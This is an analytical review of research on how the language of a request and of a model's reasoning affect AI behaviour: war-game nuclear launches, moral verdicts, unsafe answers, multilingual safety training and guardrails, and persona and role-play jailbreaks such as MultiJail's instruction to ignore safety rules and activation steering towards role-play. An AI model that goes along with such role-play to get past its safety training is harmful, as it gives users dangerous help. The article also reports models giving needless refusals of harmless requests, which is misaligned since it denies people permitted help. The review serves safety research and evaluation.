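With the same English prompt, switching the reasoning to Japanese cut launches from 28 to 11, so translation of the scenario cannot explain the drop.

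The reasoning language had the larger effect on Sonnet's decision to launch, but the request language seems to matter too. Touchent's conclusion that only the reasoning language drives the effect is therefore too strong. When Sonnet reasoned in English, switching the request from English to Japanese made little difference (28 launches against 24). When it reasoned in Japanese, the same switch cut launches from 11 to 2, and a difference that large would arise by chance about once in a hundred experiments. Japanese reasoning lowered the launch rate by 65 percentage points, averaged over both request languages, compared with 22 for a Japanese request, averaged over both reasoning languages.

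The two changes might also strengthen each other. Touchent does not report an interaction, but the counts are enough to work one out. In percentage points, it is

(6.7 − 80.0) − (36.7 − 93.3) = −16.7 points.

The 95% confidence interval runs from about −42 to +9 points. In log-odds, the interaction is −0.84, and its standard error is the square root of the summed reciprocals of the eight counts of launches and non-launches:

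√(1/28 + 1/2 + 1/11 + 1/19 + 1/24 + 1/6 + 1/2 + 1/28) ≈ 1.19.

That gives an interval from −3.2 to +1.5. Both intervals include zero, so although the data show two separate effects, they don't establish whether the effects compound. The ratios conflict too. Japanese reasoning cut launches to 39% of their previous number for English requests and to 8% for Japanese ones, which suggests compounding, but it multiplied the runs *without* a launch by 9.5 for English requests and only 4.7 for Japanese ones, which suggests the opposite. If the true interaction is 17 points, an experiment would need roughly 150 runs in each cell to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

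### The instruction to reason

In the main experiment, where the prompts had no instruction about how to reason, Sonnet launched in 40% of the English runs in the winning scenario and none of the Japanese ones. With an instruction to reason in the language of the request, the rates rose to 93% and 7%, and the gap between the languages grew from 40 points to 87.

This interaction is well beyond chance when measured in percentage points, with a 95% interval of roughly 25 to 68, but it may not exist when measured in odds. The instruction multiplied the odds of a launch by 21 in English. If Sonnet's true launch rate in Japanese was about 0.3% without the instruction, the same multiplication would raise it to 7%. A model with a 0.3% rate would show no launches in 30 runs about nine times out of ten.

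The comparison also does not switch reasoning on and off. Every prompt asked for an answer with a field for reasoning, so Sonnet explained itself in both conditions. Touchent suggests that forcing deliberate analysis in English pushes the model towards treating the decision as a strategic problem. That is plausible, but an emphatic command to analyse could have this effect without making the model think longer. Touchent also ran the reasoning models at low effort and could see only the reasoning they displayed, so any hidden reasoning may have been in another language.

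### Why Japanese reasoning might bring restraint

Sonnet's visible reasoning differed between languages in both content and conclusion. In the winning scenario, words about morality, human cost or disproportionate force appeared in 43% of the English runs, 80% of the Japanese and 93% of the French. In English, Sonnet launched in 1 of the 13 runs that contained such words and in 11 of the 17 that didn't.

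This association is weak evidence that moral language causes restraint. Sonnet wrote its reasoning and its decision together, so it may have chosen first and then explained the choice. Touchent also made the word list after reading the traces. The list includes "excessive" and "disproportionate", which a model that has already decided against a strike is likely to use to explain why.

Touchent attributes the Japanese result to associations with the atomic bombings in the training text. Japanese has words for people and objects exposed to the bombs, including pianos and streetcars, that English can express only in phrases. Yet the Japanese name for Hiroshima appeared only once in 8,646 reasoning traces. Sonnet's launches in the winning scenario also fell to zero in French, which Japanese history cannot explain. Gemini Pro 3.1 usually held back in Japanese too, but its reasoning in Touchent's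 example was that a strike was strategically unnecessary, with no mention of victims.

The board-game setting limits what these results can show about refusals. Several models, Sonnet in particular, refused to answer when Touchent asked them directly about using nuclear weapons, so the experiment presents the decision as a move in a game. A launch in the game follows the instruction to win and harms nobody, so a model could launch without any failure of its safety training. The crossed design also covers only one model, one scenario and two languages, both with plenty of training text.

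### Everyday moral judgements

*Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language* (Li, Kang and De Bie, 2026) used the same crossed design in a larger experiment on ordinary disputes. Nine reasoning models judged 847 stories from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, and 1,048 adapted from a Chinese test of moral judgement. They judged each story in both English and Chinese, reasoning in either language. In one story, wealthy parents refuse to support their son's pregnant girlfriend unless she takes a paternity test. One model condemned the parents in English but supported them in Chinese.

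On the Reddit stories, changing the reasoning language moved a model's rate of guilty verdicts by 7.2 points on average, and changing the story's language moved it by 3.5. The Chinese stories gave almost the same figures, 6.9 and 3.3. Reasoning in Chinese usually made the models more lenient. Switching the translator to Google Translate gave similar figures for eight of the models, 7.8 and 3.4.

Part of the difference comes from models that often did not reason in English about Chinese stories when told to. Among the six models that nearly always did, the shift was 5.2 points for the reasoning language and 3.5 for the story language, a ratio of about 1.5.

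However, the reasoning language did not change more individual verdicts than the story language did. In the paper's figures for each model, the story language changed an average of 18% of verdicts on the Reddit stories and 16% on the Chinese stories. The reasoning language changed 18% and 13%. Changes caused by the story language went in both directions and largely cancelled out, so a study that reports only the overall rate of guilty verdicts would miss many of them. By contrast, when the reasoning switched from English to Chinese, about two thirds of the changed verdicts on the Reddit stories went from guilty to not guilty.

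Li and colleagues tested for an interaction with a logistic regression and found almost none in either set of stories (p = 0.49 and 0.55). Their test used about 68,000 verdicts, so it is much stronger evidence for two separate effects than 120 runs of the war game. But the null result is less reliable than the number of verdicts suggests, because the regression averages over models and the interaction may run in opposite directions in different models. The verdict rates printed for individual models also do not reproduce the paper's average shifts.

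The instruction also told the model that it was a native speaker of English or Chinese who thinks exclusively in that language, which is close to a persona prompt. In a small check on 30 stories, the researchers asked three models to answer in Chinese while keeping the moral standards they would apply in English. The share of verdicts that differed from the English ones fell from 50% to 37% for Baidu's Ernie, from 29% to 25% for Qwen and from 12% to 8% for Claude. For Qwen and Claude, the change was a single verdict each. The length of the reasoning is another possible cause, because the Chinese traces had about a quarter as many characters as the English ones. A Chinese character carries more meaning than an English letter, though, so the difference in the amount of reasoning is smaller than the character counts suggest.

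### DeepSeek-R1's moral reasoning

Length is a more serious problem in comparisons that change only the language of the question. In *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology*, Marjanović, Patel and colleagues (2025) gave R1 the Defining Issues Test, which scores moral reasoning from 0 to 100. Low scores reflect self-interest, middling ones social convention and high ones universal principles. R1 scored 35 in English and 29 in Chinese. Earlier research found scores of 55.7 and 49.4 for GPT-4, which does not write a separate thinking trace. Although the scores come from different studies, the gap between the languages is about 6 points for both models, so they don't suggest that reasoning training widened it.

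R1 put more weight on collective harm and professional duty when it answered in Chinese, and more on individual needs and personal trust when it answered in English. In Chinese, it sometimes brought up Chinese government policy in dilemmas about imaginary countries. On a separate set of questions about cultural values, R1 typically wrote 500 to 700 tokens of reasoning in English and often none in Chinese, so comparing the languages on those questions also means comparing answers with and without reasoning. Marjanović and colleagues did not control which language R1 reasoned in, and their only test in Hindi was four questions they wrote themselves.

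In *One Model, Many Morals*, Farid, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested 13 open models in six languages, always with the question and the reasoning in the same language. On dilemmas with separate human judgements for each language, agreement with those judgements was highest in English (0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1) and lowest in Hindi (0.32). The explanations varied less. In the model they examined most closely, arguments from consequences were the most common in every language except Hindi, where arguments from duty were. Similar reasoning can evidently accompany different verdicts, but this design cannot show whether the language of the question or the language of the reasoning caused the difference.

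*MET* (Lee, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) is a method for improving moral reasoning that forces models to think in the user's language. The researchers asked models to judge dilemmas from the point of view of a described character, whose values determine the correct answer, and trained each model on its own successful reasoning in each language. For Qwen3-8B, the average score in Korean, Hindi and Malay rose from 52.8 to 56.2. Malay gained 12.9 points, so Korean and Hindi together lost about 2.5. The main comparison imposes native-language thinking both before and after training, so the gain cannot be credited to the thinking language.

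### Harmful requests, including Swahili and Telugu

In *Language Matters*, Tam, Wu and colleagues (2025) fixed the language in which models reasoned and measured their unsafe answers. They translated 2,000 chatbot prompts known to trigger OpenAI's moderation filter into seven languages, including low-resource ones, and tested four open reasoning models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. They set the thinking language by writing the first word or words of the reasoning trace, such as "Okay" for English or "Primero" for Spanish.

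| Language of the request | Unsafe answers, thinking in English | Unsafe answers, thinking in the request's language |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 7.7% | 7.4% |
| Spanish | 12.3% | 13.3% |
| Russian | 11.5% | 16.1% |
| Japanese | 9.9% | 9.5% |
| Korean | 4.6% | 3.8% |
| Swahili | 3.5% | 3.6% |
| Telugu | 0.8% | 1.6% |

Toxicity changed by more than a percentage point only in Russian. Average toxicity across these seven languages is 7.2% when the model thinks in English and 7.9% when it thinks in the user's language, although, according to the paper's summary, thinking in languages other than English and Chinese reduces toxicity.

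The claim fits two of the models better. The rate of unsafe answers from QwQ-32B and Qwen3-30B rose by 1 to 3.5 points in Japanese, Korean, Chinese and Spanish when they had to think in English. The four-model averages for Chinese, Japanese and Spanish rose by less than that or fell, so the other two models, which DeepSeek trained to imitate R1, must on balance have been safer in those languages when thinking in English.

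The first words of a trace may also matter for reasons other than their language. Yamaguchi and colleagues found that in models trained to imitate a larger one, small differences in the opening sentence can fully determine whether the model refuses. "Okay" and "Primero" ("first") might lead to different kinds of opening sentence even if both were in the same language. Trying several openings in each language would show how much of the effect comes from the particular words.

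In Swahili, the thinking language made almost no difference to the number of unsafe answers. In Telugu, unsafe answers doubled with native thinking, from about 64 to 128 out of 8,000, but remained rare. These results don't show that the models recognised harm equally well whichever language they thought in. On maths problems in Swahili, the same four models averaged 57% when they thought in English and 26% when they thought in Swahili. Native thinking could therefore have weakened refusals but also produced more broken answers, leaving the count of unsafe answers little changed. The results don't separate the two effects. The experiment also didn't include English requests with Swahili or Telugu thinking, so the interaction between request language and thinking language can't be calculated for either, as it can for Japanese from Touchent's counts.

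## Does safety training on English reasoning carry over to other languages?

Deliberative alignment and similar methods train a model on reasoning traces that check requests against safety rules. Most of the examples are in English, so the training makes a careful English trace more likely after an English request.

A request in Thai is unfamiliar to a model whose safety training examples were in English. If the model reasons in Thai as well, its reasoning is also in an unfamiliar language, and the habit of checking for harm may not carry over. Whichever language it reasons in, the model must then act on that reasoning when it answers in Thai. Zhang and colleagues found that this step can fail even when the reasoning is safe.

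Translating the training traces should help most if the model reasons in the user's language. If it reasons in English even when the request is in Thai, training it on Thai traces could create a language mismatch instead of removing one.

### Translated safety traces

Al Sahili tested translated reasoning traces in *Multilingual Safety Alignment Is Not “Just Translate the Prompt”*, a five-week project that the AI safety training organisation BlueDot published in May 2026. The project used STAR-1, a set of about 1,000 English examples with reasoning traces based on written safety policies. It tested a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, which was a favourable case for translated traces because it had extra training to think and answer in the user's language.

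GPT-4o mini translated the examples into Thai, Spanish, French and Hindi. Al Sahili then compared the original model with three fine-tuned versions on two sets of harmful requests, StrongREJECT and JailbreakBench. A Llama 3 model judged the answers. The table shows the share of safe answers, averaged over English and the four other languages.

| Training | StrongREJECT | JailbreakBench |
|---|---|---|
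| None | 37.4% | 57.0% |
| English requests, English traces | 66.0% | 75.4% |
| Translated requests, English traces | 80.5% | 83.2% |
| Translated requests, translated traces | 82.6% | 84.2% |

Translating the requests produced most of the improvement over English-only training, adding 14.5 points on StrongREJECT and 7.8 on JailbreakBench. Translating the traces as well added only 2.1 and 1.0 points. Still, Al Sahili concludes that translating the traces matters for safety across languages.

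Gains that small could be due to chance. If the tests used all 313 StrongREJECT requests and all 100 harmful JailbreakBench requests in each language, and each answer counts as a separate sample, the 95% intervals run from about −0.6 to +4.8 points on StrongREJECT and from about −3.6 to +5.6 points on JailbreakBench.

Only a comparison of the table's last two rows comes close to isolating the effect of the trace's language, but the final answers may have changed language too, since Al Sahili calls the last version "translated questions and answers". Moving from English-only training to translated requests may also have changed the amount of data. Al Sahili doesn't give the number of examples in each version, but using all 1,000 in each of five languages would make 5,000.

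The model fine-tuned with translated traces often did better than the English-only one, even on English requests. Al Sahili found this surprising and suggests two explanations for the results. Translated traces may remove the language mismatch between training and use, and seeing the same safety reasoning in several languages may stop the model from overfitting to English wording. The improvement in English favours the second explanation, because English-only training already matches the language of English requests. Extra training examples could also explain it. Comparing a model trained on 200 examples in each of the five languages with one trained on 1,000 English examples would help to separate the effect of variety from that of quantity.

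Al Sahili presents the explanations as interpretation rather than proof, and notes that Hindi didn't always follow the overall pattern. The project didn't measure over-refusal or report which language the fine-tuned models reasoned in. A model trained on Thai requests with English traces may have learned to reason in English about Thai requests. If so, the last two rows compare two approaches that both work, and the small difference between them is less surprising.

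### Safety classifiers that reason

Many products use a separate model, called a safety classifier or guardrail, to flag harmful requests before the main model answers them. These classifiers also have language gaps. *SingGuard* (2026) reports that many score 15 to 35 points lower on RTP-LX, a set of toxic prompts in several languages, than on an easier multilingual set, often because they miss harmful prompts in languages other than English.

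In *MrGuard*, Yang, Dan and colleagues (2025) built a classifier that explains its verdict in the language of the request. They fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on about 30,000 English examples and 6,000 in other languages, with explanations by GPT-4o mini. They then trained it with reinforcement learning, first on plain translations and then on harder versions with local slang, places and institutions. On the harder versions, the model earned extra reward if it reasoned in the language of the request.

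Without that reward, the classifier was trained on the same data but reasoned mostly in English. This comparison isolates the effect of the reasoning language much better than the BlueDot project does. The scores are F1, which combines the share of harmful requests the classifier catches with the share of its warnings that are correct.

| Test set | With the language reward | Without it |
|---|---|---|
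| RTP-LX | 89.27% | 89.55% |
| Aya red-teaming | 98.18% | 98.35% |
| XSafety | 93.48% | 93.07% |

The language of the reasoning barely affected average accuracy across languages, though a loss in one language could offset a gain in another. Yang and colleagues kept the reward for reasoning in the user's language anyway, so that users could read the explanations. *GRPO Beyond English* (2026) made a similar comparison outside safety, with nine models and 11 training languages. Rewarding reasoning in the user's language often reduced performance only slightly, but English reasoning brought larger benefits in lower-resource languages.

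MrGuard scored 96.2% on MultiJail in languages it wasn't trained on, compared with 78.3% for GuardReasoner, a reasoning classifier trained only in English. But MultiJail has no harmless requests, so a classifier that flagged everything would score 100%.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking LLM Safeguards for Low-Resource Languages via Reasoning and Alignment*, trained a smaller classifier, ConsistentGuard, from 1,000 English examples. They first trained it to reason in English, then translated the examples into French, Chinese, Japanese, Bengali and Hindi and collected its attempts in each language. Where it failed in one language but succeeded in another, they trained it to prefer the successful reasoning, with a penalty for drifting away from what already worked.

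This last stage did little to close the gap. The gap between English and Bengali grew from 6.3 to 6.8 points on one test and shrank from 11.9 to 10.7 on another.

Chen and colleagues also report that reasoning can widen the gap between languages. On ToxicChat, a set of real chatbot conversations, the English–Bengali gap was 10.4 points for GuardReasoner and 10.7 for ConsistentGuard, compared with 4.7 for the 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3, which doesn't reason. Both reasoning classifiers beat Llama Guard by about 7 points in Bengali, but their lead was even larger in English. However, these are different models with different training, and on the other test GuardReasoner's gap was slightly smaller than Llama Guard's.

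Safety classifiers may not need to reason at all. *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (2026) reports that a small classifier that gives its answer in a single step matched a much larger one that reasons. Either current tests are too easy for reasoning to help, or nobody has shown that classifiers need it. A classifier also has an easier task than a chatbot, because it doesn't have to turn its judgement into a fluent refusal in a language such as Swahili.

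### Learning from the model's own English reasoning

A model that already refuses harmful requests well in English may be able to teach itself to refuse them in other languages. In *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation*, Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026) use two copies of the same model, a student and a teacher. The student receives a harmful request in a language such as Bengali. The teacher receives the same request, its English original, and an instruction to reason in English and answer in Bengali. Either copy generates a response, and training moves the student's probabilities for each next token towards the teacher's. The teacher's parameters stay fixed, and nobody has to write or translate example answers.

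The method concentrates on tokens where the teacher is confident and the student disagrees:

weight = (1 − *H*) × (1 − *p*)

Here *H* is the teacher's uncertainty on a scale from 0 to 1, and *p* is the probability the student gives to the teacher's preferred token. If *H* is 0.1 at the start of a refusal and the student gives the teacher's choice a 20% chance, the weight is 0.72. For an ordinary word with the same *H* to which the student already gives a 95% chance, the weight is 0.045. The method then rescales the weights so that they average 1 over the response.

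Qin and colleagues trained four models on requests in English, Chinese, Arabic and Bengali, then tested them on MultiJail. The table gives the results for two of the models when the student wrote the training responses. The rates count both unsafe and invalid answers as failures, so they are not comparable with most unsafe response rates reported elsewhere.

| Language | In the training data? | Qwen3-8B, before → after | Llama-3-8B, before → after |
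|---|---|---|---|
| English | yes | 13.7% → 1.0% | 2.5% → 0.6% |
| Bengali | yes | 22.2% → 3.8% | 14.0% → 2.2% |
| Korean | no | 13.3% → 2.2% | 17.5% → 1.3% |
| Javanese | no | 19.7% → 16.8% | 39.4% → 5.1% |
| Swahili | no | 94.9% → 67.6% | 69.5% → 4.1% |
| Average of all ten | | 21.7% → 10.0% | 21.2% → 2.0% |

The gap between English and Javanese shrank from 37 points to 4 for Llama-3-8B, but it grew from 6 points to 16 for Qwen3-8B because Qwen improved far more in English than in Javanese. Most of Qwen's remaining Swahili failures were invalid answers (61% of responses) rather than unsafe ones (6.7%).

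An example in the paper shows that a Swahili answer can fail in either the reasoning or the writing. Before training, Qwen3-8B's English reasoning treated a request about sexual exploitation as a question about wedding costs. After training, the English reasoning identified the harm, but the answer was incoherent because the model writes Swahili too poorly to turn that reasoning into a clear refusal.

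English reasoning seems to account for much of the benefit. The average failure rate was 15.6% for Qwen and 7.0% for Llama with the English request alone, and 10.0% and 2.0% when the instruction to reason in English was added. The training requests were the same, so the amount of data can't explain the difference. But this comparison tests whether an instruction to reason in English helps, not whether English works better than Bengali.

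Qin and colleagues came closer to answering that question by giving Qwen's teacher a Chinese request and Chinese reasoning instructions instead. The failure rate rose only from 10.0% to 11.8%. This comparison also holds the number of requests constant, but it changes the language of both the request and the teacher's reasoning, and Chinese is another of Qwen's strongest languages.

Qwen3-8B's examples include thinking traces, but Qin and colleagues didn't compare results with thinking on and off. The other three models have no thinking mode. The effect on over-refusal is also unclear, because the paper refers to tests on harmless requests without giving refusal rates. Scores on general knowledge and school maths held up or improved, but a model can keep those scores while refusing more borderline questions. Llama-3-8B ended up failing less often than the teacher it imitated (2.0% against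 3.8%), so it may have learned to refuse more broadly.

### Templates in dozens of languages

Translating harmful requests on a large scale is difficult because a well-trained translation model may refuse to do it. Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026), in *How I Aligned Your Model*, avoid this problem by separating the harmful part of a request from its wording. Their dataset, MSafeTemp, appeared in October 2026.

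One model replaces the harmful words in an English request with labelled blanks, then translates the template. Another model checks both steps. The first model then fills the blanks in the new language, sometimes with harmful terms and sometimes with harmless ones. The requests differ in intent but barely in phrasing, so a model trained on them can't succeed by reacting to sentence structure. In some versions, the blanks contain local organisations or events. These didn't generally make models fail more often, but about 45% of the failures that occurred with only one version, local or generic, occurred with the local one.

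Neuwinger and colleagues fine-tuned models on a training set covering 44 languages, which mixed refusals and helpful answers with general instructions. They then applied direct preference optimisation to pairs of the models' own answers. The next table shows results on requests derived from HarmBench, none of which were in the training data. Each cell gives the rate before training, after fine-tuning and after preference optimisation. Apertus is an open model from Switzerland.

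| Model | Harmful answers outside English | Needless refusals outside English | Needless refusals in English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus-8B | 10.3% → 3.0% → 1.4% | 10.3% → 13.4% → 6.3% | 20.8% → 10.2% → 6.2% |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 2.3% → 3.0% → 1.3% | 23.2% → 13.5% → 6.0% | 33.0% → 16.4% → 7.7% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 21.5% → 4.3% → 2.9% | 2.7% → 28.4% → 19.8% | 10.3% → 10.3% → 10.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15.9% → 1.7% → 2.0% | 4.5% → 14.1% → 5.3% | 6.4% → 6.4% → 5.8% |

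Both Apertus models gave fewer harmful answers and fewer needless refusals. All four models got worse at maths, especially Llama, whose score on a school maths test fell from 84.0% to 68.5%.

Safety also improved in 16 languages that were tested but not used in training. The share of Apertus-8B's answers that were harmful fell from 11.0% to 2.3% in these languages, and from 10.2% to 1.1% in the training languages. Many of the 16 are close relatives of training languages, such as Bosnian, Galician and Belarusian. The improvement was much smaller in Hausa (11.1% to 6.9%) and Zulu (12.4% to 9.7%). This fits Lemofouet and colleagues' finding that most studies attribute poor transfer to a lack of pre-training data in the language.

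Including a language in the training data doesn't guarantee safety in that language either. Amharic was in the training set, yet the share of Olmo's Amharic answers that were harmful rose from 5.8% to 23.1%. The model may have become better at answering in Amharic without becoming better at refusing.

These experiments don't test whether the language a model reasons in affects its safety. The main results compare trained models with the same models before training, not with models trained on the same amount of English data, and they don't compare thinking on with thinking off. Llama-3.1-8B and the first Apertus model have no thinking mode. A reasoning model might respond differently to the training, because learning to give safe answers doesn't necessarily teach it to write safe reasoning traces.

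An English-only test would miss the rise in Olmo's needless refusals. They stayed at about 10% in English but rose sevenfold in other languages, and in Swahili they went from 0.3% to 45.1%. Some of these refusals may be reasonable, since human raters agreed with only 65% of the dataset's "harmless" labels, but disputed labels don't explain why refusals of the same requests increased.

Other models show a pattern like Olmo's. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026) compared models with and without safety training on harmless requests in English, Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic, Korean and Thai, and measured how often a judge preferred the answer from the model without safety training. By that measure, safety training reduced answer quality more in most of the other languages than in English, and in many cases it also protected users less.

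## Do personas and role-play do more damage in languages with less safety training?

Role-play can make a model much less safe in any language, but the evidence doesn't show that it adds more harm in languages with the least safety training. In the best-known experiment, the unsafe response rate rose most in high-resource languages such as Chinese and Italian. One likely reason is that a model has to understand a character to play it.

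### Personas in English

Early research on persona prompts was in English. In 2023, Deshpande and colleagues reported in *Toxicity in ChatGPT* that giving ChatGPT a persona could make its output more toxic, and Gupta and colleagues found that personas could bring out social bias in a model's reasoning.

In *Persona Non Grata*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured how personas affect models' answers to harmful requests. They wrote 25 personality profiles based on standard psychological traits and put a description of about 50 words before each of roughly 380 requests. Llama-3.1-8B gave unsafe answers 3.3% of the time without a profile and 17.3% on average with one. A profile low in conscientiousness raised this to 41.4%. With profiles, Gemma-3-27B and two Qwen3.5 models averaged between 25% and 32%.

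Li and colleagues' experiment shows that reasoning models are still vulnerable to personas, but it doesn't establish their conclusion that reasoning reduces the harm. Given the same kind of persona description, two 32-billion-parameter reasoning models, one from DeepSeek and one from Alibaba, gave unsafe answers 21.5% and 23.3% of the time. Both rates fall within the range of the four ordinary models. The reasoning models also played only 10 personas, and the experiment didn't compare any model with reasoning on and off.

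### MultiJail with a role-play instruction

Deng and colleagues combined the MultiJail requests with an instruction to role-play and ignore safety rules. The instruction was in English whatever the language of the request. The table shows unsafe response rates without and with it.

| Language | ChatGPT, plain → role-play | GPT-4, plain → role-play |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0.6% → 72.1% | 1.0% → 28.3% |
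| Chinese | 2.2% → 81.3% | 3.5% → 41.9% |
| Italian | 2.9% → 83.2% | 2.5% → 44.4% |
| Vietnamese | 7.9% → 81.3% | 4.8% → 34.3% |
| Arabic | 6.0% → 82.5% | 3.5% → 29.8% |
| Korean | 9.8% → 80.0% | 3.8% → 34.9% |
| Thai | 18.1% → 81.9% | 5.1% → 46.7% |
| Bengali | 28.3% → 83.2% | 12.7% → 38.4% |
| Swahili | 7.9% → 83.5% | 6.4% → 43.5% |
| Javanese | 8.6% → 71.4% | 11.4% → 52.4% |

The gap between English and the three low-resource languages shrank from 14.3 to 7.3 percentage points for ChatGPT and grew from 9.2 to 16.5 for GPT-4. Both changes are only just larger than chance would explain if each answer counts as a separate sample.

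GPT-4 gives the better test because its rates stayed well below 100%. Its gap for low-resource languages widened with role-play, but the gap between English and the high-resource languages widened even more, from 2.7 to 12.0 points. The wider gap for low-resource languages is therefore weak evidence that role-play does more damage in them. The next table, calculated from the published rates, compares the damage in each group.

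| Languages | ChatGPT, rise in points | ChatGPT, odds multiplied by | GPT-4, rise in points | GPT-4, odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 71 | about 400 | 27 | 41 |
| Other high-resource | 78 | 100 | 37 | 18 |
| Medium-resource | 70 | 34 | 33 | 14 |
| Low-resource | 64 | 22 | 35 | 7 |

Measured in percentage points, the instruction did the most damage in the high-resource languages other than English. Measured in odds, it did the most damage in English and the least in the low-resource languages. The English odds are imprecise because they start from only two or three unsafe answers, but this doesn't affect the order of the other three groups.

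A ceiling effect can't explain why the gap between languages shrank for ChatGPT. The average rate of unsafe answers in low-resource languages would have reached about 95% instead of 79% if the instruction had multiplied the odds by 100, as it did in high-resource languages. ChatGPT also doesn't seem to have had a fixed set of requests that it always refused, since more than 99% of the requests drew an unsafe answer in at least one language. Deng and colleagues suggest that the instruction largely determines the model's response, so the language has little effect.

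The experiment also put an English instruction before every non-English request, and the switch in language may have interfered with the model's safety training. When the researchers translated the instruction into the language of the request, ChatGPT's average unsafe response rate outside English fell from 80.9% to 58.7%, below the 72.1% for English. The drop was largest in low-resource languages, probably because ChatGPT didn't fully understand the translated instruction.

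Zhuang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive Enhancement*, found a similar failure in a test unrelated to safety. They told models, in eight languages, to answer multiple-choice questions as an expert in the subject. Llama3-8B scored 53.9% on one test with no role, 52.4% with an English role and 24.9% with a Khmer role, which is no better than guessing. Qwen3-32B scored slightly better with the Khmer role than with none. A weak model may therefore look resistant to role-play in a low-resource language because the persona prompt has stopped it from working properly.

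Multilingual safety training reduced the damage but left most of it in place. Deng and colleagues fine-tuned ChatGPT on 500 examples in ten languages, 30% of them about unsafe requests. The average unsafe response rate outside English fell from 10.2% to 4.0% on plain requests and from 80.9% to 60.0% with the role-play instruction. The odds of an unsafe response fell by almost the same proportion in both cases, to 36% and 35% of their earlier level.

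Later researchers have sometimes mistaken the role-play rates for plain ones. *Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages* (2026) reports that newer models gave harmful answers to fewer than 10% of plain MultiJail requests in most cases. It compares this with a 2023 rate of 83.49% in Swahili and attributes the fall to better safeguards. But 83.49% is ChatGPT's rate with the role-play instruction. Its rate on plain Swahili requests was 7.9%, lower than the 13.0% the newer paper found for DeepSeek.

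### The Assistant Axis in 31 languages

Models normally answer as a helpful assistant. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) found a direction in a model's internal activations that separates this default character from the same model playing a role. Pushing a model along this direction towards the assistant made it less likely to comply with harmful requests made through a persona. Their persona test covered 44 categories of harm, and they worked only in English.

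Yoo, Rozen and Harris extracted the direction separately in 31 languages for *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, which appeared in November 2026. Their main model was Qwen3-32B. They took 30 roles, such as doctor, soldier and alien, and 50 everyday questions, and had GPT-5.6 Sol translate them all. Qwen answered the questions in each role and again with no role. GPT-4.1 mini then scored how fully each answer was in character, from 0 to 3, and the team kept only answers that scored 3. The axis is the difference between two averages:

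axis = average state with no role − average state in full role-play

To compare two languages, Yoo and colleagues used cosine similarity, which is 1 if two directions are the same and 0 if they are at right angles:

similarity = (*a* · *b*) ÷ (length of *a* × length of *b*)

Similarity to the English axis ranged from 0.378 for Swahili (an angle of about 68 degrees) to 0.911 for Spanish (about 24 degrees). Two separate English extractions had a similarity of 0.969 to each other.

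| Average for Qwen3-32B | High-resource | Medium-resource | Low-resource |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity to the English axis | 0.846 | 0.777 | 0.577 |
| Responses fully in character | 82.4% | 68.4% | 37.9% |

Random noise explains little of the difference. Two Swahili extractions had a similarity of 0.886, so noise should lower the measured similarity between Swahili and English by about 7%. Correcting for it would raise that similarity from 0.378 to only about 0.41. The link with a language's share of Common Crawl also held when the team controlled for how much the language's vocabulary resembles English, and held more weakly when they controlled for how many pieces the model breaks the language's words into. Gemma 2 27B showed the pattern as strongly as Qwen did, and Llama 3.3 70B showed it less strongly.

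The axes still have something in common. When the team matched each axis with the words it makes the model more likely to produce, the best match in 26 of the 31 languages was "recommendations" or "policies", which suits an assistant in any language.

### Is the model closer to role-play in low-resource languages?

Yoo and colleagues also found that the less web text a language has, the closer the model's default state is to the role-play end of the English axis. They suggest that a smaller push could then take the model fully into character, which would fit the higher jailbreak rates in low-resource languages.

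When the team asked Qwen to play a harmless role, it did so fully in 82% of responses in high-resource languages but only 38% in low-resource ones. This is evidence against the idea that the model's default state is closer to role-play in languages like Swahili or Javanese. If it were, the model should take on a role more easily in those languages.

The two results could both hold if position on the English axis doesn't measure closeness to role-play in other languages. The Swahili axis points mostly in a different direction, so a Swahili state could score low on the English axis simply because it differs from English.

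The length of each language's own axis is better evidence, because it measures the distance between that language's default and role-play states. This axis is also shorter in low-resource languages. That could mean a small change is enough to move the model out of its default character, or that playing a role changes the model less in those languages. The low success rate at role-play favours the second explanation. But GPT-4.1 mini may have missed some successful role-play in languages it reads poorly, so the true rate could be higher than 38%.

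The team tested their explanation on harmful answers. They put the role-play instruction from the 2023 MultiJail experiment, this time translated, before requests in all nine MultiJail languages other than English. Harmful answers lay closer to the default state in low-resource languages (a distance of 0.057, as a fraction of the typical size of the activations) than in high-resource languages (0.080). This is consistent with a shorter path to harm in low-resource languages. But the comparison left out refusals. If refusals under the same instruction also stay closer to the default state in low-resource languages, the distance doesn't show that the model turns harmful more easily. The high-resource average also comes from only two languages, and the 95% intervals overlap slightly.

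The paper gives only an average unsafe response rate, though rates for each language would help to settle the matter. With its activations unchanged, Qwen gave clear and useful help with 51.1% of the requests across the nine languages. It gave no such help in Chinese, so the average for the other eight must be about 57%. The test didn't include English requests or requests without role-play, so the data can't show how much harm the role-play added or whether it added more in Swahili than in English.

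The 2023 MultiJail results also give little support to the idea that role-play succeeds most often in low-resource languages. With the English instruction, GPT-4's unsafe response rate was 5 points higher in low-resource languages than in non-English high-resource languages, while ChatGPT's was 3 points lower. Translating the instruction, as Yoo and colleagues did, lowered ChatGPT's rate most in the low-resource languages.

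### Steering and capping

To test whether the differences between axes affect behaviour, the team added a multiple of the axis to Qwen's activations while it answered:

new state = old state + α × axis direction

A positive α pushes the model towards the assistant persona, and a negative α pushes it towards role-play. Across the nine languages, the rate of harmful help fell from 51.1% to 22.9% with a strong push towards the assistant and rose to 57.7% with a push towards role-play.

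When the push was towards role-play, a language's own axis produced 2.1 percentage points more harmful help than the English axis. This difference is small, but too consistent to be chance. When the push was away from role-play, the language's own axis reduced harm slightly more than the English axis, and the difference was significant only for the weakest push (1.8 points). The English axis therefore has most of the effect of a language's own axis, even in languages where the two point in quite different directions. The difference might still be large in Swahili and negligible in Italian, because the published figure pools all nine languages.

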